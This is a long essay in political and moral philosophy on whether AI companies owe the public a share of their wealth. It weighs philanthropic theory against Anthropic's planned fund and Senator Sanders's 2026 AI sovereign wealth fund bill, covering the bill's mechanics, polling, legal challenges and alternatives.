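Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, thought such decisions belonged with the people who had made the money. In *Wealth*, an 1889 essay, he argued that industrial competition was bound to make a few people very rich and that everyone gained from the cheap goods it produced. He thought the rich should live modestly and give their surplus away during their lifetimes. Leaving it to their children would probably spoil the children, and leaving it to charity at death took no sacrifice. Carnegie therefore wanted heavy taxes on large estates, and wrote that a man who died rich "dies disgraced".

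Carnegie also thought the rich should choose how to spend the money they gave away, because the abilities that had made them rich would let them do more for the poor than the poor could do for themselves. He preferred large projects, such as libraries, to small payments that people would soon spend. That preference has some force here, because Anthropic's $75 billion comes to only $9 for each person alive, while a fund that spent all of it on preventing disease could save many lives.

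Carnegie described the rich man as a "trustee" for the poor. A trustee manages property that belongs to other people, who can demand to see the accounts and ask a court to remove him if he misuses the money. Carnegie was offering the poor less than that, since nobody could remove him. In 1892, his company cut wages at its steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and broke the union after a gun battle that killed several workers. If the steelworkers deserved higher wages, he owed them money, and building them a library did not repay it.

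His claim about ability is also doubtful. Running an AI company doesn't make someone an expert on malaria or rural schools, though they may know better than most politicians which jobs AI will soon do. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" may not even ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

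### Kant's doubt

Immanuel Kant raised a deeper objection in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), almost a century before Carnegie's essay. He wrote that people usually have money to give because an unjust government has favoured them and left others in need, and he asked whether a rich man who then helps the needy is really being beneficent. In his lectures on ethics, he suggested that someone who gives to the poor may be repaying what a general injustice took from them, even if he has personally wronged nobody.

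Suppose a corrupt council evicts Ana's neighbour from his shop and lets it to Ana at a low rent. Ana knows nothing about the corruption. She earns an extra $10,000 a year from the shop and gives her neighbour $500 every Christmas. When the corruption is discovered, the $500 looks much more like a small repayment than a gift, even though Ana stole nothing.

Kant's objection applies only to wealth that rests on injustice. Anthropic clearly did wrong by pirating books, but its $1.5 billion settlement has compensated the owners of the listed works. Inherited knowledge and luck give the public weaker claims, which apply equally to other rich companies. The public has a stronger claim based on risk, because governments have let AI companies endanger everyone without paying for it.

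How much of the fund would count as repayment depends on the size of that risk, which nobody knows. At the lower value of a statistical life used earlier, a company that exposed everyone to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would owe $830 billion. If Anthropic owed that much, its $75 billion would cover 9% of the debt and none of it would be a gift. At a 1 in 100,000 chance, the debt would be $8.3 billion, and up to $66.7 billion could be a gift.

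Kant's argument also doesn't settle who should receive the money. If Anthropic owes the farmer in Malawi for endangering her, it can't pay her by retraining office workers in Ohio, just as Ana can't repay her neighbour by giving his $200 to the food bank. The office workers may have a claim of their own, but that would be a separate debt.

### Giving as repair

In *Reparative Justice and the Moral Limits of Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli works out what Kant's doubt would require of donors. She argues that rich people who have benefited from unjust institutions should treat their giving as repairing that injustice. In her view, they are returning money that is not rightfully theirs, so they aren't free to choose causes that merely appeal to them. They should pay for what a just government would have provided, such as decent schools and health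 care for people who have gone without them.

Her view would rule out some causes that AI donors may favour. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research into wild animal welfare, expects new support for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, according to Pollard. The research may be valuable, and few governments would pay for it. But if the donors owe the money to people who lack schools or medicine, they have no more right to spend it on animals than on themselves.

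A donor could object that nobody knows what a just government would have provided, especially for the whole world. If donors decide this themselves, they regain most of the discretion Cordelli wanted to remove. Her view still narrows their choice, since hospitals are more plausible as repayment than opera houses, which it rules out. To narrow it further, donors would have to let the people they were repaying decide.

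### Whether donors may decide for the public

Critics argue that private donors lack the legitimacy to make public decisions with their money, even if the money is rightfully theirs. The political scientist Rob Reich points out in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations hold power without the checks that customers place on businesses and voters place on elected officials. When a foundation funds a bad programme, people who hope for its next grant also have reason to keep their criticism to themselves. In the United States, foundation donors get tax relief, so the public helps to pay for decisions it has no part in.

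In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that people who make large gifts can treat their fellow citizens as subordinates even while making them better off. In 2010, for example, Mark Zuckerberg announced on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* that he was giving $100 million to improve the schools in Newark, New Jersey. Many parents learned of the plan from television. Researchers later found that pupils had started making faster progress in English but not in mathematics. Even if they had improved in both, parents could still have complained that nobody asked them how their children's schools should change.

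Donors can also commit money that isn't theirs. Carnegie usually paid for a library only if the town promised to spend a tenth of the building's cost on it every year. Some towns refused, but those that accepted had less to spend on everything else.

Defenders of philanthropy reply that a billionaire who buys a yacht doesn't answer to voters either, and that it would be strange if helping people instead were less legitimate. But a donation to Newark's schools can change how the city teaches its children, which buying a yacht doesn't do. The objection depends less on how much a donor gives than on how much she decides for other people. A donor who gives poor families unconditional cash leaves nearly every decision to them, though she still chooses which families to help.

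Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it helps workers. If its products put people out of work, it will be deciding what those people need, and it has reason to prefer remedies that don't affect its business. It might be more willing to pay for retraining than for research that recommends a tax on AI. That is a good reason to give somebody else control of this part of the fund, even if Anthropic's managers are sincere.

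The objection is weaker when elected governments also ignore the people affected. American voters can complain that Anthropic is doing Congress's job, but the farmer in Malawi can't vote for Congress, and it is no more obliged to listen to her than Anthropic is. Her own government has a better claim than either to decide how public services in Malawi should work. If Anthropic's money reached her as cash, she could decide for herself how to spend it.

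### What private donors do better

Private donors can act quickly. In April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen and others launched Fast Grants, which promised scientists working on Covid-19 a funding decision within 48 hours, while government agencies often take months. If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, a fund that could pay them within weeks might prevent evictions that would happen before a slower public programme paid out.

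They can also help people in other countries when governments have little political reason to do so. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, has spent months preparing for larger donations. Pollard reports that it has invested in supplying more phones, which cost about $15 each. Recipients usually pay for them out of their first transfer. If Anthropic gave GiveDirectly $1 billion, the charity might well reach the farmer, whereas an American tax on AI profits would probably do nothing for her.

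Foundations can also try things that governments avoid. In the 1950s, when birth control was too controversial for the American government to fund, the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Reich, despite his criticisms of foundations, thinks this kind of experiment is the best justification for them. They don't need to make a profit or win the next election, so they can take risks over a longer period. But he thinks voters should then decide whether to adopt the results as public policy. Anthropic's fund could follow this model by testing a new kind of income support in a few towns, publishing the results and leaving governments to decide whether to extend it.

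These are good reasons for a country to allow large private gifts, but they don't entitle a debtor to keep control of what it owes. An LLC with no required payments can act quickly, but it could also hold its shares for decades.

### What would turn the fund into payment of a debt

For the fund to count as payment of what is owed, Anthropic would first have to accept that it owes something and explain why. Its announcement presents the fund as a new way to pursue the company's mission. Dario Amodei has said that the challenge will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" (Fortune (2026)). Here he describes sharing as important, but not as anyone's right. Admitting a debt might also invite lawsuits, which gives any company a reason to talk about benefit instead.

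The fund would then need to pay a fixed amount. Even if stockholders approve the 5%, the fund has no deadline for spending it, and every further 2% is optional. Anthropic could remove the board's discretion and set a yearly payment. But 5% of its shares is a sensible amount only if the public is owed a share of the company. If Anthropic instead owes people for endangering them, the amount should depend on the danger, which doesn't always rise when the company's valuation does.

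It would also need definite claimants. "Specific populations" could be defined as everyone alive while Anthropic builds dangerous systems, or as everyone in certain occupations who loses a job. Musk's promise of one share for each American child is clearer about who would benefit. It is still a gift, because he had no duty to make it, and a child who never received a share would probably have no case against him.

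Outside control would require moving the shares permanently to a body that Anthropic does not own. John D. Rockefeller's advisers offered a degree of outside control when they asked Congress to charter the Rockefeller Foundation in the early 1910s. To calm fears about its power, they agreed to cap its assets at $100 million and to let a panel that included the president and the chief justice veto its trustees. Congress still refused, and in 1913 New York State granted a charter without those conditions, so the public got less control than Rockefeller had been willing to give it.

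Finally, the claimants would need a right to sue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a duty to weigh "the long-term benefit of humanity", but Delaware law gives the public no right to enforce that duty. In a listed company of Anthropic's size, only stockholders who together own at least $2 million of shares can sue over it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes even stronger language from OpenAI's charter, which refers to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. People who are really owed a fiduciary duty can normally sue whoever breaks it.

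Anthropic already makes payments that meet these conditions, under its settlement with authors.

| | Amount | Recipients | Who controls the payment | Can recipients enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares if approved, with no payment schedule | Not yet named | Anthropic | No |
| Musk's gift | One SpaceX share each | American children | Musk | Probably not |
| Authors' settlement | About $3,000 per work | Owners of listed works | A court | Yes |

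None of these conditions would be enough without a reason why Anthropic owes the money, because a court can also enforce a promise a company made purely out of kindness.

The conditions also have drawbacks. A fixed list leaves people out, as the authors' settlement left out writers whose publishers had never registered their books. A schedule written in 2026 might send money to office workers even if drivers turned out to suffer the worst losses.

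Anthropic could avoid some of these drawbacks by dividing the fund. If it accepted the lower estimate of the danger, it could put $8.3 billion in an independent trust that owed each person $1, and give away the other $66.7 billion as it liked. It would then be clear which part was a gift. On the higher estimate, the whole fund would go to the trust, and Anthropic would still owe $755 billion.

Giving to other causes would not reduce either debt. If a law later required AI companies to give the public shares, Anthropic could reasonably ask to be credited for money that had already reached the same people, but not for everything it had donated.

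## Public ownership of AI companies: the 2026 United States proposals

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require every large American AI company, whether or not it admits to owing anything, to give a 50% ownership stake to a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets for the public.

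According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It does not appear to have advanced since, although the campaign group MoveOn has started a petition for it (MoveOn's *Tell Congress*). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

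### How the tax would work

The bill would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Anthropic takes in $200 million in a little over a day. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the other companies the bill would cover. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

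A company would pay by issuing new shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half of the company. The existing shareholders would keep their 100 shares, but these would be worth about half as much.

The threshold creates a cliff. A robotics start-up with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its equity. The windfall clause avoids this by starting with very low rates.

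Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued more shares would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first payment, with the government and private shareholders holding $50 billion each. It then raises $10 billion from new investors, which makes it worth $110 billion. The government's half is now worth $55 billion, and the new investors hold shares worth $10 billion. That leaves the original private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. This would be a serious cost for a company like Anthropic, which has $895.4 billion in spending commitments and may need to raise more money to meet them.

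Some analysts think the tax would drive AI companies abroad, according to The Center Square. The bill would treat a company that moves as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if its managers still run it mainly from the United States. But it could not stop investors from backing a new company in Canada instead.

### Who would control the shares

Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the government's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. With half of the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a majority, and it could usually win votes too, because many small shareholders don't vote. The tax would also apply to each class of shares separately, so Anthropic would presumably have to give the government an equivalent of the special share through which its founders hold 50.1%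 of the votes.

The government's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced profits. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

The president would pick four commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but one party often holds both posts. In that case, the other party would be guaranteed only consultation on five of the seats and a rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. The commissioners could still be more accountable than Anthropic's managers, because American voters can replace the politicians who choose the commissioners.

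### Checking the $1,000 estimate

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people, which matches the office's estimate.

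Finding the cash would be harder. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to collect $350 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI could not contribute much, because their combined revenue is about $118 billion a year.

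The table shows what a $7 trillion fund would collect at different rates of shareholder dividend.

| Shareholder dividends as a share of company value | Fund's income per year | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $103 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $206 |
| 2% | $140 billion | $412 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |

The large American companies in the S&P 500 index have paid dividends of about 1% to 2% for most of the past twenty years. At those rates, each American would get $200 to $400, and probably less at first, since fast-growing technology companies tend to pay less than average.

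The fund could make up the difference by selling shares. Roll Call reports that the bill forbids this, but the text only bars payments that "require" a sale, which seems to leave the commissioners free to sell for other reasons. They could also push companies to pay larger dividends, leaving less money for research and safety.

The $7 trillion is uncertain too. Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at its November valuation, so most of the value would have to come from companies like Nvidia and the AI businesses of large technology companies. Investors might also pay less for shares in a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. If valuations fell by 30%, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion, and 5% of it would come to about $720 per person.

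Nobody would have a right to the money. Congress would decide each year how much to spend, up to the 5%, and could put it towards health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. Alaskans have no right to their dividend either.

### Why Sanders thinks the public should own half

The bill opens with the principle that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." It treats AI as a public resource because AI's value comes from humanity's books, songs, code, conversations and scientific research.

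Calling AI a public resource assumes most of what Sanders needs to prove. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway's and Alaska's funds hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Alaska could charge oil companies because the oil was its own, but the American government does not own the knowledge in books.

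Even if inherited knowledge gives the public a claim, the bill contains no justification for setting the share at 50%. The argument also applies poorly to some of the companies the bill covers. Nvidia, for example, makes chips that are not themselves derived from people's writing, though many customers buy them to train models on it.

Sanders's second argument is about power. He wants Americans to be able to slow AI down and block decisions that could cause widespread job losses. This argument does not depend on who created AI, since people have reason to want a say in anything that could upend their lives. It fits Elizabeth Anderson's view that justice requires protecting people from domination. But it supports giving the public votes or strong regulation, even if the shares paid nothing.

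### Milder American plans

Sanders's bill cites OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the general idea. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Sanders told reporters he wants to go further than OpenAI's Sam Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. Roll Call quotes him suggesting that taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give people investments. His argument is based on need, so it would not justify these payments if AI made its owners rich without putting anyone out of work.

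President Donald Trump has talked about companies giving "pieces" of themselves to the public, making the public "a partner". Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls Sanders's bill a "supercharged version" of stakes the administration was already discussing. According to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Trump ordered officials in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, and his government has since taken holdings in companies such as Intel and US Steel. DeHaven notes that an executive order cannot create such a fund.

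Altman had proposed a more definite scheme in 2021, the American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain valuation would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and every adult American would receive cash and shares (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*).

Altman's plan would distribute the same amount each year as Sanders's, though it sounds much gentler than taking 50% at once. If the companies in Sanders's plan are worth $14 trillion, 2.5% of that is $350 billion, or about $1,300 for each of roughly 270 million adults. Altman's annual transfers would also continue, leaving the original shareholders with half their initial stake after about 28 years and a little over a quarter after 50. However, shareholders would have much more time to adjust, and recipients could sell their shares without waiting for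 companies to pay dividends. Many might sell cheaply, as Russians did with their privatisation vouchers.

### What Americans told pollsters

In July 2026, news outlets reported that nearly seven in ten Americans supported the transfer of shares. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 adults whether they supported a law that would make AI companies hand over half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public".

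Verasight told 849 respondents only that "a Senator" had proposed the law, and 69% of them supported it. It named Sanders to the other 841, and 64% supported it. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.8 percentage points, which implies about 4 points for each half, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. Among respondents who weren't given Sanders's name, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the law. Republican support was 48% when he was named (Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026)).

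Respondents could not answer "not sure", and most supporters chose "somewhat support" rather than "strongly support". The question also did not mention the commissioners, the effect on savers' investments or any alternative. In an earlier June poll that let people choose several AI policies, a tax with payments to the public was the most popular choice, but only 39.9% picked it (Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026)).

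Mentioning the government seems to make a large difference to poll results. Americans seem to like the idea of owning part of the AI industry more than the idea of their government owning it for them. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, although 43% favoured the government's stake in Intel and 38% opposed it. A CNBC poll in July 2026 also found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026).

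The polls are good evidence that compulsory sharing could win votes, but because the respondents would receive the money, their support does little to show that anyone has a right to the shares.

### Taxing profits instead

Congress could raise as much money by taxing an AI company as by owning shares in it. Suppose the company from the earlier examples, with profits of $6.4 trillion a year, owes American tax on all of them. At the present federal rate of 21%, it would pay $1,344 billion, more than the $1,036 billion due under the windfall clause. If it paid out the remaining $5,056 billion to its shareholders, a government that owned half the shares would get another $2,528 billion, for a total of $3,872 billion. Raising the tax rate to 60.5% would bring in the same total without any public ownership.

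A profit tax brings in cash even when a company pays no dividends, and Congress can let companies deduct what they invest so that new projects remain worthwhile. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes two other options: Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use, and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Both would raise money from companies that have yet to make a profit.

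Shares also have advantages over taxes. They are harder for companies to avoid, because a company that books its profits in Ireland still has to treat its shareholders equally. They also give the public part of a company's expected profits now, whereas a tax might not raise money from those profits for years.

The main difference is that shares come with votes. But regulation can also control companies, and the draft SAFE AI Act includes a power to block dangerous models. Directors might learn of a dangerous plan earlier than a regulator would, which is a reason to put public representatives on company boards, but the public does not have to own half of a company for that.

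### The government as owner and regulator

DeHaven warns that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, since it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. The Commons cites a Guardian opinion piece that argues Norway's stakes in oil companies made it harder for the country to press them on the environment.

The bill tries to prevent this by telling the commissioners to promote safety even when it costs money. But voters would also have a financial stake in the fund. Suppose a new safety rule delayed several AI products and reduced the fund's value by 10%. At the 5% rate, each American's payment would fall by about $103 a year. Smaller dividends can be unpopular, as they have been in Alaska, so members of Congress might hesitate to support the rule.

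A government that relies on taxes from AI has a similar but weaker conflict, because few people know how much of their income depends on taxes from a particular industry. A yearly payment labeled as coming from AI would make the connection obvious.

Zuckerman worries that AI companies might welcome a fund as protection against regulation and Chinese competition. The bill bans bailouts, but a later Congress could repeal the ban if a company's failure threatened everyone's payment. The fund could also weaken competition at home, because a price war that helps customers would hurt an owner of half of every competitor. The bill therefore forbids the commissioners to coordinate rivals' behaviour.

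However, owning half of every competitor could make AI safer. In Bova and colleagues' model of an AI race, firms cut back on safety because they are averse to losing. The fund would benefit equally whichever American company won, so its directors would have no reason to take risks to help one beat another. They could still feel pressure to take risks to beat companies in China.

### Who would bear the losses

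Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true in the sense that the government would pay nothing for its shares, so it would have no invested money to lose.

But people can come to depend on income from shares the government got for free. A 50% fall in AI shares would cut the sum available to each American from $1,029 to about $515. The government would have lost no investment, but if Congress had been spending the money on health care, it would have to cut services or find the rest elsewhere.

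This risk would be larger than in Norway, whose fund invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, because Sanders's fund would begin with shares in a single industry. One benefit for workers is that the payments would tend to rise if AI companies prospered by replacing them. But if AI disappointed investors and the stock market crashed, people could lose their payments and their jobs at the same time.

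Public ownership would also weaken compensation for harm. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay $1 billion to a company that its agents had hacked, the public would bear half the cost through its shares. And if AI companies owed everyone $830 billion for endangering them, Americans would in effect pay half of it themselves.

### Whether Congress could take the shares

Reason describes the bill as an "outright seizure of property". The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a court applied that rule here, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion for shares worth $7 trillion, so the public would gain control of the companies but no wealth.

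Sanders's defenders can reply that the bill imposes a tax, and the Supreme Court said in 2013 that taxes are not takings. But the government would collect this tax by taking half of a company instead of money, which looks similar to the programme in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). That programme had required raisin growers to set aside 47% of one year's crop for the government, to keep prices up. The Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers might receive part of the proceeds.

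The comparison isn't exact, because shareholders would keep all their shares and lose value only through dilution. Congress could also strengthen its case by letting companies pay in cash. But the Constitution also requires a direct tax on property to be divided among the states by population, which would be impractical for AI companies. The bill avoids the word "property" and calls the levy an excise on AI activity, but a court might still treat it as a property tax. No court has ruled on a tax quite like this one, so its chances are hard to judge.

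Even if the tax is constitutional, it could fall on the wrong people. Anyone who sold Anthropic shares in November would keep the whole gain, while the buyers would lose half of what they had just bought. Ordinary people with savings in index funds would also lose money. According to Zuckerman, seven technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value. If half of those companies' value came from AI and the tax took half of that, a retired teacher with $200,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about $16,700, equal to about 16 annual payments of $1,029. Someone with no savings would receive the full payment and lose nothing.

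None of this shows that compulsory sharing is unjust in itself. Governments tax people to pay for roads and schools without proving that taxpayers owe drivers or pupils anything. An elected Congress could likewise tax AI companies because the money would do more good elsewhere, provided it treated similar taxpayers alike. It would need an argument from entitlement only if it claimed, as Sanders does, that it was collecting what already belongs to the public.

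### A claim for humanity and payments for Americans

The bill's findings say that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". The bill would pay $1,029 to each person in the United States and nothing to anyone elsewhere, including the farmer in Malawi. If everyone alive had an equal claim, each person would get about $42, and Americans would be entitled to about 4% of the money, or $14 billion of the $350 billion.

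The farmer could even lose from the tax. The OpenAI Foundation, which exists to benefit all of humanity, may help her, but the tax would cut its stake in OpenAI from 26% to 13%. At end-of-2025 values, that would move about $70 billion to a fund that can't help her. Anthropic's planned fund would shrink from 5% of the company to 2.5%. Foreign pension savers who own American technology shares would also lose money and get no payment.

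The best reason for a national fund is that Americans have claims that people elsewhere lack. Their taxes paid for much of the early research behind AI, and they are the people American companies can most easily dominate. But the bill does not rely on what taxpayers spent, and that spending would justify a particular sum rather than half of every company. The arguments from inherited knowledge and shared danger give Americans no stronger claim than anyone else.

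Sanders could also say that every government should look after its own people. South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued that AI's benefits "must also go to the public" (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). South Korea can tax Samsung, but Malawi has no large AI company, so the farmer would still get nothing if each country shared only the wealth of its own companies.

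Congress could improve on this without waiting for a world government. If it reserved a tenth of the $350 billion for the poorest tenth of the world's people, each American would give up about $103 a year and the farmer would get about $42. A charity such as GiveDirectly could deliver the money.
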